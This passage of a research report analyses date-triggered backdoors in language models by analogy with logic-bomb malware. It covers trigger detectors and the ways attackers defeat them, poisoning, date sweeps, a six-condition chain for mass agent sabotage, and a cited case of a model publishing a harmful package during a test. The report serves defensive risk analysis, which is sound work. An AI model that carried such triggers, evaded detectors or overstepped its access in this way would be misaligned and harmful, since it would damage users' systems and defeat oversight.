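| Haselhorst and colleagues | a trusted model and ordinary prompts | better than random ranking in 8 of 8 | no rate, because it only ranks prompts | no |
| Khilar | the original model and at least five clean fine-tuned ones | part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | could not name a number |
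| Li and colleagues | harmful and harmless prompts | strings about as effective as the triggers | no rate reported | yes, one of four |

The detection rates in the table are not comparable, because each method was tested on different models and triggers, and "found" means something different in each row.

#### Watching the model's internal features

Other methods examine what happens inside a model when the trigger appears. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes features that almost perfectly distinguished prompts with a language-switching trigger from other prompts. But turning off these features often failed to stop the model from switching languages. Removing the payload usually required finding different features, further along the path from trigger to response.

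That experiment used prompts already known to contain the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger can compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning. Khilar notes that the leading method requires passing around 100 million tokens of text through both versions of the model, and takes tens of hours on a graphics processor. Khilar also cites an attempt to trace triggers with sparse autoencoders. The attempt succeeded on toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

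A simpler monitor checks activations while the model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which such a monitor, trained on general examples that did not reveal the trigger, scored a triggered input higher than a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. With a date trigger, the monitor would have nothing to detect until the date arrived or a tester supplied that date. The monitor could then block the payload if it had been installed and still worked on that model.

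### When the attacker knows the method

Khilar also found ways to defeat the weight-reading method. Adding the method's own score to the training as a penalty cut recovery to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength. The backdoors still fired on every triggered test, and normal accuracy did not change. Another attack trained the backdoor only into layers that the method does not read, then filled the layers it does read with other changes. Recovery fell to 0 of 16 models, and in eight of them the backdoor worked as well as before.

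Haselhorst and colleagues tested their own method against a similar penalty, using the Harry Potter backdoor. Here the penalty reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to between 13 and 48 per cent, depending on the version. They take this as tentative evidence that an attacker can't hide from the method without weakening the backdoor.

But an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor. In five of the six versions, the Harry Potter prompts fell outside the top ten groups, so a defender who read only those groups would have missed the prompts. In the version that worked 48 per cent of the time, they ranked 31st. A time bomb that goes off on half the machines that carry it can still do serious harm. However, the 48 per cent version also fired on 8 per cent of inputs that should not have triggered it, which might expose it during ordinary testing.

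Detectors of hidden triggers also have theoretical limits, as detectors of conventional time bombs do. Khilar cites proofs that someone who directly constructs the weights of certain simple networks can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection will find. An attacker who can only poison training data may have less freedom. One paper Khilar cites argues that poisoning can plant a trigger only if the trigger is learnable, and that a defender with the weights can then reconstruct it.

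### Small models, fixed phrases and informed testers

Apart from GPT-4.1 and Li and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, nearly all the models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for larger ones. Khilar cites a family of detectors that classify models by their weights alone. These detectors separated poisoned models from clean ones perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Backdoors may also be harder to remove from larger models, since they persisted most in the largest models in Anthropic's 2024 experiment.

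Most of the triggers were fixed words or phrases. None of the detectors varied the date systematically, as a date sweep does for software. Nor were they tested on a trigger that required the model to work out the date from other clues, such as a news story in the prompt. A string search might recover "Current year: 2025" piece by piece, but a trigger based on an inferred date has no single string to recover.

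The experiments often tested few clean models. Khilar's six are too few to show a low false positive rate, because a method that wrongly flagged 39 per cent of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the six. As with app stores, even a rate of 1 per cent would be a burden, producing about 100 false alarms in a collection of 10,000 models.

The testers also usually knew more than a real defender would. Li and colleagues accepted a string as a trigger if it worked at least 90 per cent as well as the original, which nobody could check without the original. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of prompts they knew were close to their triggers, though they expected any large collection to contain similar ones. Khilar took more care, committing to a written method before creating the triggers for the main test, but still built both the backdoors and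 the detector.

A harder test is a contest in which one team hides triggers and others look for them. Khilar cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, where methods that adjusted the input step by step recovered about 16 per cent of the triggers, about the same as random sentences did. Methods from 2026 might do better, but even in a contest, the entrants know that there are triggers to find.

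## How far the malware record carries over to AI systems

The formula for harm uses the number of systems, and for a virus each computer is one system. Many companies offer hosted language models, which run on the provider's machines and are reached by customers over the internet. One set of weights can therefore serve thousands of customers, so it makes more sense to count deployments, meaning each product or office tool that someone has built on a model, with its own instructions, data and permissions. Other companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and each downloaded copy then has a separate history, much as an infected PC did.

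### Reach

Michelangelo had to spread from machine to machine and probably reached well under 1 per cent of PCs. If a hosted model has a hidden trigger at release, every deployment of that model has it from the first day. The factor *a* is then the model's share of all deployments, which could be tens of per cent for a popular model.

The South Korean wipers of 2013 are a closer parallel to hidden triggers in AI systems than any virus, because the attackers installed them through the victims' own update servers. US-CERT warned afterwards that central management services "could be compromised and used to subvert all other security controls". It rated the wiper a low risk to American infrastructure because it was built for South Korean targets, but expected the same approach to work in many ordinary companies. A model provider is in a similar position to the update server, but supplies far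 more organisations.

We can't estimate from the malware record how often attackers would get that far. The South Korean intruders logged in with stolen passwords and could see that they had succeeded, but someone who publishes poisoned web pages can't see whether a developer collected them, whether a filter removed them or whether later training erased the backdoor. Most attempts might leave *a* at exactly zero.

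Central distribution also changes the purpose of a delay, because a virus needed time to spread and a hosted model doesn't. A date could still help a trigger go undetected in the developer's tests before release, and the delay could give customers time to grant the model access to more of their systems. The NuGet packages are therefore a better guide than Michelangelo to why someone might put a date trigger in a model.

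### Uniform software and correlated failure

In 2002, Microsoft Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that this dominance was itself a danger. They wrote that recent worms had spread so fast because they required little guesswork about their targets. Spares, such as a backup generator, protect against random faults but do little against an attack that can reach every machine, because the spares have the same weakness. Only a mixture of different systems limits that kind of failure.

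The argument seems to fit hosted models even better, because customers of the same hosted model use identical weights, while Windows PCs differ in their programs and settings. Running a second copy of a model to check the first protects a company against some random errors, but not against a date trigger that both copies share.

Critics replied that identical software doesn't make identical targets. In *Monoculture*, a debate between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Aucsmith argued that diversity costs money and that computers with the same operating system already differ in their defences. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, qualified the argument he had signed with Geer seven years earlier. He noted that the Storm worm had hit between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because their patches, settings and networks differed. He also thought two operating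 systems offered little more protection than one, since South American potato farmers rely on hundreds of varieties for theirs. Geer later wrote in ACM Queue that the most puzzling question in the debate was whether identical computers help or harm security.

These differences matter less for a planted trigger than for a worm. A firewall can keep a worm out of a PC, but a trigger in the weights is already in every deployment, so variety among deployments doesn't reduce *a*. It does affect the later factors, because deployments differ in whether they state the date, what requests they receive and which tools they allow. Some customers will also use an older version or one they have fine-tuned.

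Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended keeping the shared software and varying each copy automatically. Rearranging a program's layout in memory, for instance, can defeat an attack that depends on something being at a fixed address. It wouldn't defeat a logic bomb that is part of the program, because the rearranged copy still does everything the original did.

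Suppose each model has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a time bomb. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone is affected. If four models share the market equally and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one has a bomb rises to 3.9 per cent, but that would usually affect only a quarter of users. The chance that all four have one is 1 in 100 million. The average share of users affected is 1 per cent in both cases, but the worst case is far less likely with four models. If the four developers collected the same poisoned web pages, much of this protection would be lost because their risks would no longer be independent.

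### Survival to the date

Infected floppy disks could lie in a drawer for years, and IBM's researchers were still seeing the Jerusalem virus more than seven years after its discovery. Hosted models are retired sooner. Anthropic's page *Model deprecations* lists a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated 19 February 2025, which the company retired exactly a year later. Claude 3 Haiku lasted about 25 months. Anthropic plans to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. The waits of three years or more in the NuGet database packages are longer than the lifespan of any of these three models.

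Someone who poisons web pages has a harder time choosing a date, because they don't know the release date either. Suppose a model trained on the pages is released 6 to 18 months later and stays in service for at least 12 months. It could be retired as early as month 18 or released as late as month 18, so no date is certain to fall within its service life. If the attacker picks too late a date, the model will already have been retired. A date that is too early makes a threshold condition true while the developer is still testing the model, and the payload may then reveal the backdoor.

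Retiring a model doesn't remove the poisoned data, so a developer who trains the next model on the same web pages could unknowingly plant the same backdoor again. More clean data might not help, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The trigger could then persist through several models, much as Code Red came back each month after most of its copies had gone dormant. However, as the trigger year approaches, new training data will contain more harmless text that mentions it, which should weaken the link between the year and the payload. None of the experiments with planted backdoors measured how quickly that happens.

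Downloaded models are more like the floppy disks. Satoshi Matsuoka of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that adapted, compressed and offline copies may stay in use after a developer withdraws the original. He also cites an experiment called BadAgent, in which further training on clean data generally left the attack success rate above 90 per cent. An owner therefore can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded copy has removed a backdoor. A hidden rule stored in the notes that some assistants keep between sessions will survive even if the model is replaced entirely.

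### Reading the date

About half a per cent of computers seem to have a date that is wrong by a day or more. Language models do much worse if nobody tells them the date, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the next verb was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied year. In 13 models without assistant training, the implied year was on average about ten months from the end of the training data. The researchers also asked models for the year directly, and after fine-tuning, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the training data.

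A model that never receives the date keeps behaving as if its training data had just ended, so a trigger set for a later year might never fire, however long the model is deployed. Some models also place the end of their training data too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 as its cutoff, although the developer's date was August 2023, and that Claude Sonnet 4's answer was nine months too early.

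Telling the model the date helps, but how much depends on the model. van Adrichem and colleagues stated the current year in the instructions, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. A model with 1 billion parameters gave the right year about 51 per cent of the time, or 95 per cent if its training had included such a line. Three Qwen models with 4 billion or more parameters were always right, but a Gemma model with 27 billion was right only 30 per cent of the time. Few models in real use will be told that it is 1900 or 2250, so *r* may be higher in practice than in these tests.

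A date trigger could thus coordinate deployments whose instructions state the date, as the standard instructions for some models do. In other deployments, the trigger would fire when a user happened to mention the date or paste in a recent news story, and in some it would never fire. The South Korean wipers could fire within the same minute because each PC had a clock, but a model's payload also has to wait for someone to send a request.

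Firing too early is a greater risk for the attacker. Requests to draft calendars, write novels set in the future or forecast next year's sales can all contain future dates. Suppose a service answers 10 million requests a day and one in 100,000 contains a date that satisfies the trigger. The payload could then appear 100 times a day before the real date. The Jerusalem virus's side effects exposed it months before its first destructive date, and early firings could also expose a model's trigger. Exposure is much more likely if the payload is conspicuous. If the payload is a security hole in code, users might attribute 100 extra holes a day to the model's ordinary mistakes.

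In the experiments with a year trigger, the payload followed roughly 60 per cent of triggered requests. At that rate, five triggered requests give a 99 per cent chance of at least one payload, so *f* is close to one for a busy deployment, as with the NuGet packages.

### Detecting the trigger

Once analysts had a copy of Michelangelo, they could find the virus on any disk by searching for a 16-byte pattern. Part of this advantage carries over to AI systems. A provider that finds a backdoor in a hosted model has found it for every customer using that model, and anyone who downloaded an exact copy can confirm that their files match the backdoored model's. But fine-tuning or compressing a model changes the numbers stored in it, so a byte pattern could miss an altered copy even if the backdoor still worked.

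Removal also gets easier once the trigger is known, as it did with viruses. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a way to remove a backdoor by editing a model's weights without retraining. In the models tested, the backdoor was represented by a single direction, or pattern of change, in the activations. Deleting this direction entirely made the models less safe because it overlapped with the directions that lead a model to refuse harmful requests, so the method edits one layer after another and preserves the overlap. Across six attacks on two families of models, it left the lowest attack success rate of the methods compared, and it completely removed a code-injection backdoor.

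The first case is hard to find because a model's weights contain no readable date check. A tester can instead try a date sweep, putting one date after another in the prompt. Five years contain about 1,826 days, so asking 200 programming questions for each day requires 365,200 answers. At ten seconds an answer, 100 copies of the model could finish in about ten hours. If the payload appears in only 30 per cent of triggered answers, the chance that 20 questions all miss it is 0.08 per cent. One late date is enough to test for a threshold trigger, as it is in software.

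A model's answers are harder to judge than a wiped disk, because models write some insecure code whatever the date. The tester has to look for days on which they write more of it. A statistical test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would flag about 91 of the 1,826 days by chance, and the tester would have to repeat the questions for those days.

As with ordinary software, the sweep can miss a trigger that requires a second condition, such as the presence of a particular company's name or of a tool that the tester hasn't connected.

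Unlike in ordinary malware, the date that matters to a model may not be the one it is given. When van Adrichem and colleagues stated a year in the prompt, the year implied by a small model's verb tenses matched it in only 1.7 per cent of cases. The best of the larger models they tried matched it in 53 per cent. Testing a range of dates in the prompt would therefore mostly miss a backdoor tied to the implied year. But such a backdoor would also be a poor time bomb, because the implied year doesn't advance with the calendar. A developer's routine update might still set it off, since fine-tuning on text with altered years moved the implied year exactly to a target of 2029 and to within a year of a target of 2041. A tester with access to the weights could look for the backdoor by editing them to change the implied year. In all eight attempts, such edits brought it to within six years of the target.

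An attacker might also train a model to react to news from after its training data ended. A tester in 2026 can write "2 March 2028" in a prompt but can't supply that week's real news. Invented news might set off a backdoor that reacts to any unfamiliar event, but so could a user's short story.

### Harm and recovery

A wiper needs only permission to write to the disk, but a language model's text has no effect until a person or program acts on it. In a deployment used only for conversation, the payload could be dangerous advice or insecure code given to someone who trusts it. An agent, which is a model with tools for running commands or changing files, can do damage more directly. Matsuoka recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, in which a model had unintended internet access during a security test. The model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems in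 about an hour. The case involved no hidden trigger, but a triggered model with the same access could presumably have done the same.

Recovery is easier when the model is hosted. Once Anthropic has retired a model, requests for it return an error. Customers normally get at least 60 days' notice, but a provider that discovered a time bomb could presumably cut the model off within hours. Nobody could cut off CIH that way, because its copies were on hundreds of thousands of separate PCs.

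Withdrawing a model stops new harm but doesn't undo earlier harm. If a model has written insecure code for six hours, the code stays in customers' programs until someone finds it. Cutting off a popular model also stops every deployment that depends on it at once. Offline backups, which US-CERT recommended after the 2013 attack, would protect files from an agent as they do from a wiper. Investigators could still study a withdrawn model if the company had kept its weights, as Anthropic promises to do in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

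### Matsuoka's chain of conditions

Matsuoka's analysis, published in August 2026, takes its example from *Star Wars*, in which a command called Order 66 turns soldiers with implanted chips against their commanders. He asks what would have to be true for many AI agents to destroy data together in this way, and finds six conditions:

- *I*: a hidden rule is present in the model, its stored notes or the software around it.
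- *D*: the rule survives until it is needed.
- *T*: something activates the rule.
- *A*: the surrounding software lets the agent carry out a harmful action.
- *W*: valuable targets are within reach of that action.
- *U*: detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage small.

The rule also has to affect enough agents, and he describes three routes. It can arrive with a widely used model or add-on (*R*ᵢ), or an attacker can write it into agents' stored memory after release (*R*ₛ). Both routes need a trigger that reaches many agents (*R*ₜ). In the third, infected agents pass the rule to one another (*R*ₚ). With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the whole chain is:

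I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U ∧ [(Rᵢ ∧ Rₜ) ∨ (Rₛ ∧ Rₜ) ∨ Rₚ]

A defender can break the chain by making any one of the first six conditions false. Otherwise, they must block all three routes. They can do this either by stopping both the spread of the trigger and the spread between agents, or by securing releases, stored memory and messages between agents. Scanning new models blocks only the first route.

A date trigger is much harder to keep from reaching AI agents than a secret phrase. An attacker has to send the phrase to the agents, and a filter might catch it on the way. Operators supply the date themselves when they tell their agents what day it is. An operator could leave the date out, but an agent that books travel or pays invoices needs it.

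Matsuoka prefers controls on *A*, *W* and *U* because they work even if nobody can tell whether the model has a backdoor. For example, a separate program can check each action an agent proposes and block bulk file deletions. The possible damage also depends on the deployment. A model without tools can't delete anything, and an agent confined to a disposable workspace can damage only that workspace. Agents that share memory, messages and broad permissions remain open to all three routes.

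These controls have drawbacks, and people often don't use them. One system that keeps untrusted data from directing an agent's actions completed 67 per cent of the tasks in a standard test. In a laboratory experiment with a worm that spread between agents, isolating the agents from their host computers reduced complete infections to zero. Yet none of the 82 public configurations that the experimenters could examine had this isolation switched on.

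Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the whole chain, and no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model's weights. Experiments have demonstrated the parts separately, but he warns against treating this as evidence that they have ever worked together. One near miss came in July 2025, when an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. It told the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error kept it from running. As with the Sunday virus, the code was widely distributed, but a programming mistake reduced *f* to zero.

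### Bombs that nobody has reported

The malware record contains only bombs that fired or that someone found. Dark Reading's *South Korea Changes Story On Bank Hacks* mentions a rare exception, Woori Bank, which officials said the attackers of March 2013 had also targeted but had not infected. Even this failure probably became public only because the same attack succeeded elsewhere. A virus that reached forty PCs and died out before its trigger date would have left little trace, so averages from famous cases probably overestimate *a*.

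The experiments on models have a different bias, because researchers may well have been more likely to publish the backdoors that worked. The published success rates come from competent attacks, and many real attackers would do worse.

The absence of confirmed backdoors in released models is also hard to interpret, because the real detection rate is unknown. Suppose 20 released models had backdoors and investigators had a 5 per cent chance of finding and confirming each one. The chance of confirming none would be 36 per cent (0.95²⁰). If investigators had a 50 per cent chance with each model, the chance of confirming none would be about one in a million.

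Dates add to the uncertainty because any hidden triggers in AI systems may be set for dates still in the future. The trigger dates of 1990s viruses passed long ago, and a destructive virus on millions of machines would have been hard to miss. But a model with a trigger set for 2028 may have behaved normally in every deployment so far.

### A virus and a hosted model compared

Matsuoka chooses not to multiply his conditions together as probabilities, because the available experiments used different scales and settings. That is a fair objection to any forecast of *H* for AI systems, but a hypothetical example can still show which assumptions matter most.

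Suppose there are a million PCs and a million deployments. For the virus, assume that 0.2 per cent of the PCs receive it and half of those still have it on the trigger date. Of the PCs that still have it, assume that 60 per cent are running with the correct date, and that the payload fires on 95 per cent of these and does lasting harm in half the cases where it fires. *H* is then 285 PCs.

The estimate for the hosted model assumes that 20 per cent of deployments use it and that the provider has a 30 per cent chance of still offering the same version on the trigger date. It also assumes that half of the model's deployments have access to the current date, and that the payload fires in 90 per cent of those before the provider cuts the model off. Only 1 per cent of these firings are assumed to do lasting harm, because most deployments have no dangerous tools or have a person checking the output.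 *H* then averages 270 deployments, almost the same as for the virus.

The table shows what happens when one factor at a time varies over an assumed range and the others stay fixed.

| Factor | Virus: assumed value and range | *H* for the virus | Model: assumed value and range | Average *H* for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.2% (0.01% to 4%) | 14 to 5,700 | 20% (5% to 40%) | 68 to 540 |
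| *s* | 50% (10% to 90%) | 57 to 513 | 30% (5% to 90%) | 45 to 810 |
| *r* | 60% (30% to 90%) | 143 to 428 | 50% (10% to 90%) | 54 to 486 |
| *f* | 95% (80% to 100%) | 240 to 300 | 90% (50% to 100%) | 150 to 300 |
| *h* | 50% (20% to 90%) | 114 to 513 | 1% (0.01% to 10%) | 3 to 2,700 |

Reach affects the virus's result most, changing it by a factor of 400 across a range that runs roughly from the low estimates for Michelangelo to the South Korean government's figure for CIH. For the hosted model, the share of firings that do lasting harm, *h*, matters most, and its highest value is 1,000 times its lowest. These rankings depend on the ranges, and all the ranges for the model are guesses. But even if *h* ranged only from 0.1 to 3 per cent, a factor of 30, it would still affect the model's result more than survival, which comes next with a factor of 18.

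The number of harmed deployments would also be less predictable for the AI model than the number of harmed PCs would be for the virus. The provider either still offers the model on the trigger date or doesn't, so the average of 270 comes from a 30 per cent chance of 900 harmed deployments and a 70 per cent chance of none. For the virus, if each PC were harmed or spared independently of the others, *H* would have a 95 per cent chance of falling between about 255 and 315. Publicity would widen that range, because it leads many owners to clean their PCs at once, but it would rarely reduce the number to zero.
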